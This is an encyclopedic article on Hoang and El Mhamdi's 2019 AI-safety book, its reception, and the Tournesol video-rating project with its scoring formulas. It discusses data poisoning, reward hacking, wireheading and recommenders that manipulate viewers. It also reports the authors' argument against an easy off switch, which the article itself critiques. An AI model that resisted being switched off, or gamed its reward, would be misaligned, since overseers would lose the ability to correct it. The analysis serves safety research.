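# "Le fabuleux chantier" (2019) and the later work of its authors, Lê Nguyên Hoang and El Mahdi El Mhamdi

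## What the book argued in 2019

*Le fabuleux chantier*, by Lê Nguyên Hoang and El Mahdi El Mhamdi, is a French book on AI safety for readers with no background in the subject. EDP Sciences, mostly a textbook publisher, published it in November 2019. The full title means roughly "the fabulous endeavour to make artificial intelligence robustly beneficial". Hoang and El Mhamdi dropped an earlier title, "AI kills". By "robustly beneficial" they mean AI whose effects stay good despite bugs, bad data, attacks and uncertainty about values. Their main example is YouTube's recommender system, the algorithm that chooses which videos each user sees.

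Both men were then at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. Hoang was a mathematician, and EPFL's *In a new book, IC scientists draft a roadmap for beneficial AI* introduces him as the creator of Science4All, a popular-science YouTube channel, and the author of an earlier book on Bayes' theorem. El Mhamdi had just finished a PhD in EPFL's Distributed Computing Laboratory. Interviewed in January 2019 for Practical AI's *Staving off disaster through AI safety research*, he said he had trained as a physicist and helped found Mamfakinch, a Moroccan news platform, during the Arab Spring. The site's long investigations drew few readers, while a three-minute video of an activist talking into a basic camera would spread widely.

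El Mhamdi's research asked what a system can still do when some of its parts fail or give false information. Computer scientists call a participant in a shared computation Byzantine if it may behave in any way, including maliciously. El Mhamdi explains the name in the Future of Life Institute's *The Byzantine Generals' Problem, Poisoning, and Distributed Machine Learning* (2019). Three generals surround a city and must agree whether to attack or retreat. General A favours attack and B favours retreat. C, whom the city has bribed, tells A "attack" and B "retreat", so A attacks alone. Comparing messages does not help, because if B reports that C said "retreat", A cannot tell whether C or B is lying. If a third of the generals are corrupt and messages are unsigned, no procedure can guarantee agreement. Users of a video platform are in the generals' position, since any of them can click, like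 and comment dishonestly.

### Why the authors thought it urgent

This account is based on the chapter-by-chapter summary that El Mhamdi and Hoang posted on the Effective Altruism Forum while finishing the manuscript. The book has three theses: making AIs beneficial is urgent, it is a huge challenge, and all sorts of talented people should therefore get the best possible conditions to help. The book's purpose was to persuade readers of the third.

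The book's case for urgency starts with the scale of YouTube. People watched more than a billion hours of it a day, an average of half an hour for each of its two billion users, and the site had more views than Google had searches. Hoang and El Mhamdi attributed 70% of views to recommendations. Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets Report* (2021) also gives 70%, but as a share of watch time, or about 700 million hours a day. By either measure, the algorithm picks most of what people watch. A chapter on the history of information argues that language, writing and printing each changed societies by changing how people handled information, so machines that process it cheaply and in bulk should be expected to do the same.

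The book then argues that AI already kills, though not on purpose. Its reasoning is that a system built to maximise attention spreads whatever holds attention, and it gives two examples: anti-vaccine content and the stigmatisation of minorities in Myanmar. El Mhamdi expanded on the vaccine example on Practical AI. New parents search for medical advice on vaccines and land on a video about a pharmaceutical conspiracy, and the platform then recommends more like it. He pointed out that the World Health Organization had just listed vaccine hesitancy among the major threats to health, and cited a 30% rise in measles. He also cited a report, which he called less reliable, of some 1,600 deaths of young people a year from preventable diseases.

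Those figures show that people fall ill and die for want of vaccines, but not how many parents would have chosen otherwise under a different ranking of videos, which the claim depends on. Later work on a related question, whether YouTube radicalises its viewers, gives some reason for caution. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi et al., 2024) reports that no study supports the early, alarming accounts. Audits in which bots or people blindly follow recommendations do find ideological bias, but studies of real users over months suggest that people's own preferences explain more of what they watch. This work doesn't rule out that the recommender affected vaccination, but "AI already kills" was inferred from a plausible mechanism and an enormous audience, and nobody had measured the effect.

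Hoang and El Mhamdi thought that slowing AI development could not work on any large scale. Money and political rivalry drive it, as does a moral motive, since AI promises real gains in healthcare, energy and research. Writing on the forum as len.hoang.lnh, Hoang said the book gives a compelling argument that fighting AI progress is morally wrong, though he granted an "equally compelling flip-side" for anyone worried about powerful AI. The book's argument therefore favors leaving the pace alone and working to make the most influential systems beneficial. The call for a moratorium came years later, with the work on large AI models.

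The last part of the case concerns human-level AI. The authors argued that it had at least a 1% chance of arriving by 2025, and that 1% was enough to worry about. They based the estimate on surveys of experts, the poor record of expert predictions and some theoretical considerations. Human-level AI had not arrived by the end of 2025, which is consistent with the estimate, and as of late 2026 the pace of progress since then makes the figure look cautious. They were careful not to make their first thesis depend on this estimate, so a reader who thought human-level AI was a fantasy could still accept the thesis because of YouTube alone. Hoang took the same position in *Short-term AI alignment as a priority cause* (2020), where he ranked the alignment of existing systems first among the world's priorities, whatever one thinks of the long term.

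### Why they thought it hard

Competition limits how demanding safety measures can be. A measure protects people only if the most powerful systems use it, and competing companies will not adopt one that greatly reduces performance. Hoang and El Mhamdi called these limits constraints on the constraints. They saw some advantage in monopolies here, because monopolies can plan further ahead. They also distinguished making beneficial AIs from making AIs beneficial. The second is harder, because it means changing systems that somebody else already owns and profits from.

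Hoang and El Mhamdi departed most from common sense on the off switch. Switching off YouTube's recommender would mean persuading much of the company's board, so in practice almost nobody can do it. They then argued that an easy off switch could itself be a flaw, because a hacker or a tired, drunk or blackmailed engineer could misuse it. Security engineers treat this kind of back door as a weakness, and by the same reasoning Hoang and El Mhamdi wanted AI that is safe "despite humans".

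This is a good argument for designing an off switch carefully, but a weaker one for having none. It covers the risk that the wrong person stops a good system, but not the risk that nobody can stop a bad one. Which risk is worse depends on how far one trusts the system's objective, and the rest of the book gives little reason to trust it. El Mhamdi had worked on "safe interruptibility", the problem of letting people interrupt a learning system without the system learning to avoid interruption. He thought people already faced this problem in everyday life. He told EPFL that millions of people could not turn off their smartphones because the apps had learned how to hold their attention.

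Alignment, in the book's sense, means making an AI's objective reflect what people want, or would want after careful thought. Hoang and El Mhamdi call it nearly necessary and nearly sufficient for making powerful AI robustly beneficial. One difficulty is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once someone makes it a target. For example, watch time may track enjoyment until an algorithm is designed to maximise it. Another difficulty is reward hacking, in which a system scores highly in a way its designers did not intend.

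Hoang and El Mhamdi wanted AI to follow people's volitions rather than their stated preferences, even if those could be measured faithfully, because psychologists have found many biases and inconsistencies in people's judgments. A volition is what a person would want to want after reflection. Someone may prefer to watch a cat video but want to be the sort of person who prefers mathematics videos. They adopted "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes a superintelligence that would do what people would want if they knew everything it knew, thought as fast as it did, and had better self-knowledge and self-control, to the extent that most of them would then agree.

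Arbital presents this as a target for an extremely advanced AI whose makers are extremely confident that they can align it. Applying it to YouTube is a stretch, because no recommender in 2019 could work out what a viewer would think after learning everything relevant. It would also give a company an excuse to override what its users ask for, by claiming to serve their better selves. Hoang himself suggested on the forum that aligning recommenders might be harder than aligning human-level AI, because people have to get the objective right without such an AI to help them.

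### Five jobs

Hoang's *A Roadmap for End-to-End Robust Alignment* (2020), first posted in 2018, divides robust alignment into five jobs, each done by an algorithm with a human name. Erin collects data, Dave uses them to infer the state of the world, Charlie scores how desirable that state is, Bob turns the scores into rewards, and Alice acts. Two of these algorithms could well be a single program. The Robustly Beneficial Wiki, which Hoang and El Mhamdi ran with colleagues at EPFL, calls this the ABCDE roadmap. The book's later chapters cover much the same ground.

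Suppose a parent types a question about vaccines into YouTube, and the system has to choose between a paediatrician's explanation and a slicker video claiming that vaccines cause autism.

**Erin** gathers the data the choice depends on: who watched each video, who liked it, and ideally facts from outside the platform, such as measles counts. Much of this data is unreliable, and some of it is malicious. Data poisoning means inserting false or malicious data into what a model learns from to change its behaviour. On a video site, a group of campaigners can do this by liking, commenting and posting, without breaking into the system. Hoang suggests cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant storage. These help by establishing where a piece of data came from, but a sincere opponent of vaccines can still sign a falsehood. Collecting better data also reduces privacy, and he treats balancing the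 two as a major open challenge.

**Dave** has to work out what is probably true, both about vaccines and about what will happen if the parent sees either video. Hoang's tool is Bayes' rule. For a theory T and data D,

P(T|D) = P(D|T) × P(T) / P(D)

so a theory gains credit when it made the data likely and when it was plausible to begin with. One of the theories can be that somebody has tampered with the data. The rule also tells Dave to keep several theories in play and never to believe one completely. Going through every possible theory would take far too much computation, so in practice Dave can only approximate. Ordinary bias is a danger here as well as sabotage: people who comment on vaccine videos are not a fair sample of parents.

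El Mhamdi's own research bears most directly on this step. Large models learn through gradients, which are lists of small corrections to the model's internal numbers, and the standard method averages the corrections from many sources. A few extreme values can move an average a long way. If a billionaire walks into a room of poor academics, the average wealth in the room rises above a million. In the same way, a few hyperactive accounts could pull a recommender toward the autism video. The median solves this problem for single numbers such as salaries, because one extreme value cannot move it far. But a gradient may have millions of entries, and there is no obvious way to rank such lists from lowest to highest. El Mhamdi and his colleagues designed algorithms, among them Krum and Bulyan, that behave somewhat like a median and come with proofs that learning still converges when a limited fraction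 of the sources are malicious. An attacker can still have some influence, because gradients from honest sources always differ slightly in every direction, and a malicious gradient can add up those small differences and put the total into a single direction.

He acknowledged two limits. He did not know how YouTube combined its users' behaviour, so his account of the platform was a thought experiment. His guarantees also require an honest majority, which he doubted existed on vaccines, because people who think vaccines are safe seldom make videos saying so. For such topics he was looking at ways to give known experts, such as the Pasteur Institute, more weight than the crowd, though the difficulty then becomes choosing the experts.

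**Charlie** scores the outcomes. Say Dave expects the paediatrician's video to lead to more vaccinated children and the other one to longer viewing. People disagree about how much each of these matters, and Arrow's theorem and other famous results in voting theory prove that no method of combining preferences has every desirable property. Hoang settles for scores "good enough" to avoid catastrophe. One method he favours, majority judgment, takes the median of everyone's scores. If three people give an outcome 2, 3 and 9, the group's score is 3, and the third person gains nothing by saying 900 instead. The method assumes that a 5 from John means the same as a 5 from Jane, which standard utility theory does not justify.

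People cannot vote on the algorithm itself either, because a moderation system with d yes-or-no settings has 2^d versions, which is over a thousand for ten settings and over a million for twenty. Hoang proposes learning a model of each person's preferences, for instance from comparisons between pairs of options, and having the models vote. Charlie should then correct the models toward volitions. The parent may click on the frightening video and still, on reflection, want the accurate one. Hoang calls this mostly a prediction problem, but nobody can observe a person's better self to check the prediction. His one concrete suggestion is to trust what people answer when asked over what their behaviour implies. He also expects that people will sometimes find their better selves' judgments repellent, and has no method for persuading them.

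**Bob** is the least finished of the five. If Bob simply rewards Alice with the score Charlie expects, Alice can get a higher reward by interfering with the scoring than by choosing better videos. If Charlie relies on users saying they feel well informed, the recommender can favour videos that leave people feeling certain, and the autism video may do that very well. At the extreme, the system corrupts the computation of its own reward, which researchers call wireheading and the book compares to a person taking drugs. Small errors in the score matter too. Hoang cites work on Goodhart's law that he did with El Mhamdi and Sébastien Rouault. They found that when the gap between a measure and the true goal has a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that very large gaps are not rare enough to ignore, maximising the measure can make its correlation with the goal negative.

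Bob's rewards therefore have to give Alice a reason to protect Erin, Dave and Charlie, and even to improve them. Hoang proposes raising the reward when Erin's data are more reliable and lowering it when Dave reports more uncertainty. In the example, Alice would gain by getting health authorities to certify facts about vaccines. But somebody has to measure reliability, and that measure could itself be gamed. If the reward only penalized reported uncertainty, Alice could avoid the penalty by making Dave overconfident. Improving the other components also uses resources that could have gone into better recommendations, so Bob must balance the two. Hoang says that it is unclear how to create the right incentives and that judging how well the other components perform is an open problem. In the book, Hoang and El Mhamdi call the design of such rewards perhaps the most critical and most neglected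 challenge of all.

**Alice** finally picks a video. The framework is reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward, and adjusts its internal numbers to collect more reward in future. Hoang calls Alice the real danger, because only Alice acts on the world. An algorithm that is right 99.9999% of the time but takes billions of decisions a day still makes thousands of errors daily, and attackers can look for the cases it gets wrong. Learning by trial and error also harms people, since showing the autism video to a thousand parents to see what happens is itself harmful. Hoang therefore wants Alice to simulate consequences before acting and to ask for help when unsure.

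Dividing the work this way helps only if people can solve the parts separately, and Hoang hopes that the parts are independent enough for that. Bob's problem suggests that they are less independent than he would like. Alice's choices change what users watch and say, which changes Erin's data and everything that depends on it. Each job also needs many copies on many machines, so that no single crash or hack brings down the whole system, but new components might then behave well until there are enough of them to take over. Hoang warned that the roadmap was probably "full of gaps and false good ideas".

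The third thesis draws on this list of unfinished work. Charlie's job needs psychologists and specialists in voting as much as programmers, and Bob's is partly economics. The authors also call for mathematicians, jurists, legislators, investors and managers, and propose a "computational moral philosophy" that would put ethical questions in terms a computer could act on in the time available. They borrowed the phrase "philosophy with a deadline" for this from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. For readers who wanted to start, the last chapter suggests learning machine learning, funding research or setting up a discussion group, and the wiki was to have separate pages of research questions for journalists, medical doctors and a dozen other professions.

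## How the book was received

### "AI kills"

Criticism of the book began before Hoang and El Mhamdi had finished it. With the manuscript due on 30 September, they posted a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good, and asked for comments. They still planned to call the book "AI kills", although other effective altruists had already questioned the title.

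El Mhamdi and Hoang openly called the book's title clickbait. They wanted a large audience because they thought it would help AI ethics spread faster inside companies. They expected many people to misuse the title, but trusted that a three-minute conversation with a calm person would be enough to justify it. They also planned to print the subtitle in large type and had written an apology for the title into the first chapter. But most people who see a provocative title never have that conversation, and El Mhamdi and Hoang conceded that the book's appeals for calm would work only on those who read it. The title was also an odd choice for a book in which they blame YouTube's algorithm for spreading whatever holds attention.

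One commenter argued that a less sensational title would lose some readers but keep the better informed ones, and would make AI safety less likely to turn into a confused political quarrel. The commenter also doubted the value of discussion inside companies, believing that the field mainly needed academic researchers. The authors replied that they wanted companies such as Google and Facebook to organise research on AI ethics, for example by sharing the dilemmas they faced and perhaps some of their code. They also feared that targeted conversations with academics would reach too few people. Public talks had gone well, but they were worried about the media. A second commenter remained unconvinced, and the authors then gave in and changed the title.

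The new title did not resolve every concern about politics. The summary called a race between AI developers inevitable, and another commenter warned that such talk might speed the race up. The commenter thought general readers would seize on political rivalry because it is easier to follow than the technical problems. The authors did not reply to this. Their argument that safety measures must be cheap enough for competitors to adopt depends on competition, so they could hardly have dropped the subject. But they could have dropped the word "inevitable", since competition limits what companies will accept whether or not anyone could have prevented it.

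A commenter named Paul, who knew Hoang's videos, complained that the summary showed only AI's harms and treated AI too much like a person. Paul wrote that an AI is only a function that makes a prediction from input variables. Hoang answered that the book does cover the benefits, and that he had avoided dwelling on them so as not to upset people with a negative view of AI. Somebody asked why that would upset them, but got no answer. Hoang agreed that personification has bad side effects and said the book should probably discuss it, but he found it very useful for anticipating what a reinforcement learning system will do. It does seem useful for prediction, since anyone who imagines that a recommender "wants" watch time will often guess correctly what it recommends. But saying "AI kills" also suggests that the algorithm is to blame, which draws attention away from the company that chose its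 objective.

### After publication

EPFL held a launch for the book on 28 November 2019 and put a video of it online. Independent reviews in French are very hard to find, and none has turned up in the press, on readers' sites or from French effective altruism groups. Most of the available commentary comes from EPFL, where both men worked, and from Hoang and El Mhamdi themselves. Hoang had expected viewers of his YouTube channel, Science4All, to be the book's base audience. *Lê Nguyên Hoang*, a short profile in Polytechnique Insights, lists more than 220,000 subscribers for the channel, so some of the response may have been in videos and the comments under them. The subscriber count doesn't show how many people read the book, and there is no evidence that the book changed anything at YouTube.

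The few accounts of the book differ on its subject. EPFL presented it as a book about algorithms already in use, and quoted El Mhamdi saying that nobody needs "far-fetched, sophisticated AI" to see the urgency. EcoCloud, an EPFL research centre, went further in February 2020 and described the worry about sentient robots as a distraction from present problems. It also reported that the authors assign ethical questions about AI to computer scientists. This is a misreading, because El Mhamdi complained to EPFL that computer scientists and ethicists each leave such questions to the other, and the book's main thesis is that people from many professions are needed.

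In April 2020 both authors appeared in a Swiss broadcast. The published summary, *How to make artificial intelligence work for you* (2020), names the "superintelligence" that AI "will doubtless soon become" as a major issue. It was published by Avis d'experts, a joint project of Swiss universities and the broadcasters RTS and RSI.

EPFL's version is closer to the book's argument. Hoang and El Mhamdi's case for urgency did not depend on human-level AI, and "doubtless soon" is much stronger than their estimate of at least a 1% chance by 2025. But EPFL's version leaves out how seriously they took advanced AI. Both accounts separated the two subjects more sharply than Hoang did. In *The fabulous endeavor*, a talk in English, Hoang (2020) counted YouTube's recommender among "today's most powerful AIs", and he later went much further.

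A group called Robustly Beneficial formed around the book at EPFL. It met regularly in Lausanne, and outsiders could ask to join. Hoang, El Mhamdi and Louis Faucon wrote most of the Robustly Beneficial Wiki, which describes YouTube as "arguably" the most important case of AI ethics today. Its example of an urgent dilemma is how to respond to someone who searches for "is climate change a hoax?"

The three also recorded a podcast, Robustly Beneficial, which set out to discuss one paper a week and reached at least 23 episodes. Early episodes covered Hoang's roadmap and Lucas Maystre's EPFL thesis on learning people's preferences from comparisons, an idea that Tournesol later used. During the pandemic they discussed contact tracing, the ethics of clinical trials, and the competition between pro- and anti-vaccination views online. One episode complicated the book's own story by covering a study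 that found that seeing opposing views on social media can make people more polarised, which suggests that adding variety may not cure filter bubbles. Another discussed a course on "computable philosophy" that Hoang and El Mhamdi had proposed, continuing the book's "computational moral philosophy". The latest episode listed is about *The Social Dilemma*, a Netflix documentary on the harms of social media, with which the hosts partly disagreed.

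The English edition, which EPFL had announced for 2020, seems never to have appeared. On *Lê Nguyên Hoang*, an undated page on his own site, Hoang says his first book came out in English as *The Equation of Knowledge* and calls the translation of this one "hopefully forthcoming". *El Mahdi El Mhamdi*, a Polytechnique Insights profile from after he had become an assistant professor at École Polytechnique and a research scientist at Google, still lists the book as "upcoming". By then its subtitle had changed to "Robustly Beneficial Information", which doesn't mention AI. People who didn't read French had only the forum summary, the talks, the wiki and the podcast.

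### Is a recommender a case of the alignment problem?

The most detailed argument about the book's main example took place on LessWrong, a forum whose members have long been interested in the dangers of advanced AI. *Tournesol, YouTube and AI Risk* appeared there about a month after Tournesol, Hoang's project for rating YouTube videos, opened its site to contributors. Its author asked whether the project mattered to people working on AI alignment. Hoang gave feedback on the post, though he made the case differently on his own wiki page. According to the post, he thought YouTube's algorithm had a high probability of becoming artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, within something like ten years. The post's author had at first dismissed the idea and still thought it less likely than Hoang did, but no longer found it ridiculous.

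The case for it is that YouTube has both the incentive and the resources. Better recommendations make YouTube money, so it has a reason to keep improving the model. The model can learn from everything on the site, where people upload 500 hours of video a minute, showing nearly every kind of human behaviour. Google, YouTube's parent company, can pay for very large models. It had recently built a language model with a trillion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. YouTube could therefore build AGI if that requires only bigger models.

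One commenter objected that such a recommender would cost more than it earned. GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of the time, cost about 6 cents per 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Powerful AI would probably need a model several orders of magnitude larger, so the price might reach 6 cents for a single token, while YouTube's video-makers earned 1 to 3 cents per ad view. The post's author pointed out that the relevant figure was YouTube's own income, but the commenter doubted that it was more than a few times higher. If computing already cost within a factor of ten of the revenue it brought in, the commenter estimated, a model 100 times bigger would pay for itself only if revenue rose about thirtyfold. Ads would have to become so appealing that people visited YouTube just to see them. The commenter became less sure after writing this out, because GPT-3 was about 100 times bigger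 than GPT-2 and much better.

The calculation assumes that YouTube would run the large model for each recommendation, which it would not have to do. People upload 500 hours of video a minute, or 720,000 hours a day, and watch about a billion hours a day. The cost of analyzing each uploaded hour would therefore be spread over nearly 1,400 hours of viewing on average. A large model could analyze every video once, and a cheaper model could then match videos with viewers. This makes the cost objection much weaker, but it helps Hoang less than it might seem, because the cheaper model would then be the one choosing videos to maximize watch time.

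The same commenter also made a simpler objection, that YouTube was not trying to build AGI, so another rich company that was trying would build it first. This objection has held up better. As of late 2026, the most capable general systems are models that companies, including Google, deliberately built to be general. Hoang's ten years are not over, and YouTube could put one of these models inside its recommender. But the general ability would still have come from elsewhere, and the argument depends on it coming from the pressure for better recommendations.

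Others asked how dangerous a system could be if it could neither redesign itself nor make its own videos. The post's author thought the GPT models were evidence that AGI might not need self-improvement. On making videos, Hoang replied that YouTube holds so much material that it probably already has something quite close to a broad request, such as "someone arguing against Thomas Kuhn". This argument works for influencing viewers but less well for a "takeoff", a rapid rise in AI capability. The post's author accepted that human AI researchers would probably have to use the recommendations to design a more general system.

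The danger described in *Tournesol, YouTube and AI Risk* comes from a thought experiment called Predict-O-Matic, in which someone builds a machine whose only purpose is to answer questions about the future. Because its answers change what people do, the machine can become more accurate by giving self-fulfilling answers or by making the world easier to predict. The post suggested that a recommender could do the same. For example, if it showed many people a video saying that a stock was about to crash, they would sell and cause the crash. Few powerful people would take a YouTube recommendation at face value, but slightly influencing two billion users might matter as much as strongly influencing a few leaders.

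A commenter pointed out that whether a system learns to do this depends on how its designers train it. In supervised learning, they score a model on how well it predicts past data, which it cannot change, so taking account of its own influence would not improve its score and might lower it. But in reinforcement learning, if the reward includes a viewer's watch time over the following months, the system can get a higher reward by changing the viewer's tastes. The post's author agreed that the problem applied more to reinforcement learning and cited a paper on a recommender trained this way that researchers had tried out on YouTube. Outsiders could not tell what YouTube's actual algorithm did.

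The stock example is also weak because YouTube's algorithm maximises viewing and gets no reward for accurate forecasts, so crashing a stock would help it only if the crash made people watch more. Polarisation is a better example, because people with stronger political views may watch more political videos. The commenter offered a more modest explanation even for polarisation: a polarising video sometimes leads one viewer to watch many more, and the algorithm can exploit this without any understanding of its effect on society. The author replied that this was enough to cause trouble, since the algorithm could learn which video works best on each kind of viewer and so build better and better models of how to influence people. The reply is sound about what could happen, but the post also treated polarisation as something YouTube was already causing, and the later studies of real users described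 earlier give much less support to that claim.

Even if YouTube's algorithm never comes near AGI, it is a case of the alignment problem by the book's definition, because watch time is a poor measure of what viewers would want on reflection. Hoang's case for aligning existing systems first therefore doesn't depend on his forecast. But many people who worry about AGI mean something narrower by alignment. They fear a system that pursues a goal its makers did not intend and is capable enough to stop them from correcting it. YouTube's recommender may be doing roughly what YouTube wants. To that extent, the conflict is between a company and its users, and a law or a different business model could settle it without any progress in alignment research. Recommenders do share part of the technical problem, because their designers also have to learn what people value from unreliable data and decide what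 to do when people disagree. But working on them offers much less practice in controlling a system that understands its overseers and works against them.

The post's more cautious argument started from this common ground. Tournesol would produce a large collection of human judgments, which researchers could use to compare methods of value learning, meaning ways for an AI to infer what people care about. Because real contributors make mistakes and some cheat, the data would also show whether the assumptions behind alignment schemes were realistic. This argument doesn't depend on there being an AGI at YouTube or on the company's cooperation. However, opinions about videos are a small part of what people value, and a method that learns them well could fail on anything else.

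It also needs data that attackers have not overwhelmed. One commenter feared that a few trolls with bots could wreck the ratings. The commenter suggested a button for disputing a rating, which would give the disputed user less weight until they explained themselves. A member of the project replied that its algorithms were "by no means a final solution" and that the team hoped the database would encourage research on better ones.

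## Tournesol: scoring videos by collective judgment

Tournesol, French for "sunflower", is a website where people compare YouTube videos in pairs and an algorithm turns the comparisons into a public score for each video. The Tournesol Association, based in Switzerland, runs it and publishes its code. Hoang has been its main public voice, and both he and El Mhamdi co-wrote the 2021 paper that introduced it.

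### Why they started with data

The book had called for research on every part of the alignment problem. In *Tournesol*, Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021) argued that the first step had to be a large and secure collection of human judgments. Their rule is that "any algorithm trained on uncontrolled data must not be trusted". Recommenders and language models learn mostly from what users write and do, which leaves them open to data poisoning. Many people were evidently attempting such manipulation, since Facebook had removed billions of fake accounts in a single year. El Mhamdi's robust learning methods could not replace secure data, because those methods need an honest majority.

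Their conclusion that no safe learning algorithm could exist yet, since nobody had such a collection, is too broad. An algorithm meant to follow human judgments does need judgments that attackers didn't write, but a hospital that trains a model on its own X-rays controls its data reasonably well. Secure judgments also wouldn't make YouTube safe by themselves, because its recommender would still learn from clicks and watch time. Hoang and colleagues concede that how to use their database for alignment is an open question, and it is arguably the hardest one the project raises.

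They also had a political reason. Journalists, teachers, lawmakers and health officials used to decide much of what the public heard, but platforms had taken over that role. Platforms banned a sitting US president before any court had ruled on his conduct, and often had to decide what counted as Covid-19 misinformation months before the health authorities did. Tournesol was meant to let the older institutions make judgments that software could then apply billions of times a minute.

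### What a contributor does

A contributor picks two videos and moves a slider toward the better one. By default, the only question is which of the two should be widely recommended. Contributors can also compare the videos on nine optional criteria, including reliability, clarity, whether a video encourages better habits, and whether it is safe to show to viewers who may misunderstand it. They can state how confident they are, from 0 to 3, and keep their ratings of any video private. Private ratings still affect the scores, while public ones go into a database that anyone can download.

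The team chose comparisons over star ratings because people use stars differently. If only very demanding mathematicians rate a mathematics video, it may get a lower reliability score than a sloppy video whose audience is easier to please. Asking contributors which of two videos is better avoids part of this problem, but it takes more effort because they need to have watched both.

The site records how long contributors take and how they move the slider. Hoang and colleagues hoped to use these traces to tell considered judgments from snap ones, and so get closer to the volitions that AI should follow, according to the book. In 2021 they planned to research this but had no method yet. A long pause, for example, may mean that the contributor was thinking carefully or had stepped away.

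### From comparisons to scores

Since September 2023 Tournesol has used a six-step scoring system called Solidago. It estimates how much to trust each account, assigns voting rights, computes each contributor's own scores, puts everyone's scores on a common scale, combines them, and converts the result into a number for display. A second paper also called *Tournesol* (2022) described an earlier design with four steps.

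**Trust.** Tournesol is vulnerable to Sybil attacks, in which one person gains influence by creating many fake accounts. Its main defence is to check contributors' email addresses. It trusts addresses at EPFL, the World Health Organization or Reporters Without Borders, because nobody can easily create thousands of them. It doesn't trust Gmail addresses or those at personal websites, whose owners can create as many as they like. Since this rule excludes most of the public, contributors can also vouch for one another.

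Vouching needs a limit, or one dishonest member could vouch for an army. In Solidago, trust shrinks by a factor β each time an account passes it on. Suppose β is 0.8 and a fully trusted account has trust 1. The accounts it vouches for receive at most 0.8 between them, the accounts that those vouch for receive at most 0.64, and so on. The total is

β + β² + β³ + … = β/(1−β) = 4

A malicious user can give fake accounts at most four full accounts' worth of trust in total, however many they create. This is a strong guarantee for a video that thousands of people have judged, but a much weaker one for a video that only five have judged.

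**Voting rights.** Solidago next sets how much weight each account has on each video. An account without a trusted address or vouches can still have some influence, but the system limits the combined weight of such accounts. In the 2021 version, a contributor's weight on a video also grew with the number of times they had compared it with others. After R comparisons, the weight was R/(R + 3), which is half the maximum after three comparisons and three quarters after nine.

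**Individual scores.** Say a contributor compares the paediatrician's vaccine video, on the left, with the one claiming that vaccines cause autism, on the right. The slider position r runs from −10, meaning the left video is far better, to 10, meaning the right one is. Let θ be the left video's score minus the right video's. The comparison adds this amount to a total called the loss:

ln(sinh θ / θ) + rθ/10

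Solidago picks the scores that minimize the total loss. The formula belongs to a family of models discussed in *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025), which Hoang co-wrote. The model assumes that every slider position is equally likely if two videos are equally good. If one is better, positions on its side are more likely, because the probability of a position r is proportional to exp(−rθ/10). Averaging that exponential over the whole slider gives sinh θ / θ, and the negative logarithm of the probability is the loss, apart from a constant.

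Solidago also adds a prior, a penalty that pulls scores toward zero. It has weight 0.02 and adds 0.01 times the square of each score. With only two videos, the scores settle at θ/2 and −θ/2, so the prior comes to 0.005θ². The loss is smallest where its slope is zero, which gives

coth θ − 1/θ + 0.01θ = −r/10

If the contributor moves the slider halfway to the left, r is −5 and the right-hand side is 0.5. The solution is θ ≈ 1.7, so the paediatrician's video gets about 0.85 and the other about −0.85. If the contributor moves the slider all the way to the left, r is −10 and the right-hand side is 1. Without the prior, the best gap would then be infinite, because coth θ − 1/θ approaches 1 as θ grows but never reaches it. With the prior, the gap is about 10 and the scores are about 5 and −5.

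The 2021 version used ln(1 + exp(rθ)), with r rescaled to run from −1 to 1. There, a slider left in the middle gives ln 2 whatever the scores are, so rating two videos as equally good had the same effect as not comparing them. In the newer formula, a slider in the middle pulls the two scores together.

**A common scale.** Moving the slider from halfway to the end makes the gap between two videos' scores almost six times as large, so scores depend heavily on how far a person tends to move it. Hoang and colleagues give the example of two contributors who had rated similar videos. "aidjango" stayed near the middle, while "le_science4all", which shares the name of Hoang's channel, went much closer to the ends. Their scores would differ even if they agreed about every video.

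Stretching each person's scores to fit the same range does not solve this. Suppose Ana and Ben would agree on every video, but Ana has compared only excellent ones and Ben only poor ones. Stretching both sets of scores to run from 0 to 1 gives Ben's least bad video the same score as Ana's best. In his slides at EPFL, Youssef Allouah states the general result that when voters have each scored only some of the items, no way of normalising their scores separately lets the median reliably recover an order on which they all agree. Each voter's scores have to be scaled using other voters' scores. If Ana and Ben have both scored the same two videos, and the gap between Ana's scores is twice the gap between Ben's, then Ben's scores need doubling. This works only where people have scored some of the same videos. In 2021 the network of comparisons had a dense centre, but many videos had only weak links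 to the rest.

**Aggregation** follows the principle "one contributor, one unit force". Extreme votes can shift an average a lot, so the 2021 formula penalises the absolute distance between each contributor's score and the video's global score. Each contributor therefore pulls the global score with a fixed strength, however far away their score is. With many contributors, these pulls balance at the median.

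A further term pulls every global score toward zero, which protects videos that few people have rated. With the settings Tournesol used in 2021, a video needed many people to agree before it could get a high score. A contributor of weight w who was the only one to score a video could move its global score by at most w/2. Three comparisons gave a weight of 0.5, so that contributor could move the global score by at most 0.25, even if their own score for the video was 5.

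This limits how much one person gains by exaggerating, but not how much a large group gains by taking part, so the trust step has to come first. It also doesn't guarantee that honesty is always a contributor's best strategy. In a related system, contributors provably do best by reporting their true preferences, but Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that this result does not quite apply to Tournesol, mainly because contributors give comparisons instead of scores. Contributors can still choose which comparisons to make, so someone could hurt a rival's video by comparing it only with excellent videos.

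**Display.** Finally, Solidago converts the combined scores to a readable scale. The website ranks videos by these scores and lets each visitor choose how much each criterion counts. A browser extension adds the recommendations to YouTube's home page, where people can see them without a Tournesol account.

### How far it has reached

VentureBeat's *Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations* reported that Tournesol offered recommendations in English, French and German and that two technology companies, PolyConseil and Kleis, had helped to build it. The association was short of money and programmers from the start, and in 2021 it was looking for funds to hire developers. According to *Tournesol, YouTube and AI Risk*, Hoang thought that work on the website and an Android app mattered most for reaching a large audience.

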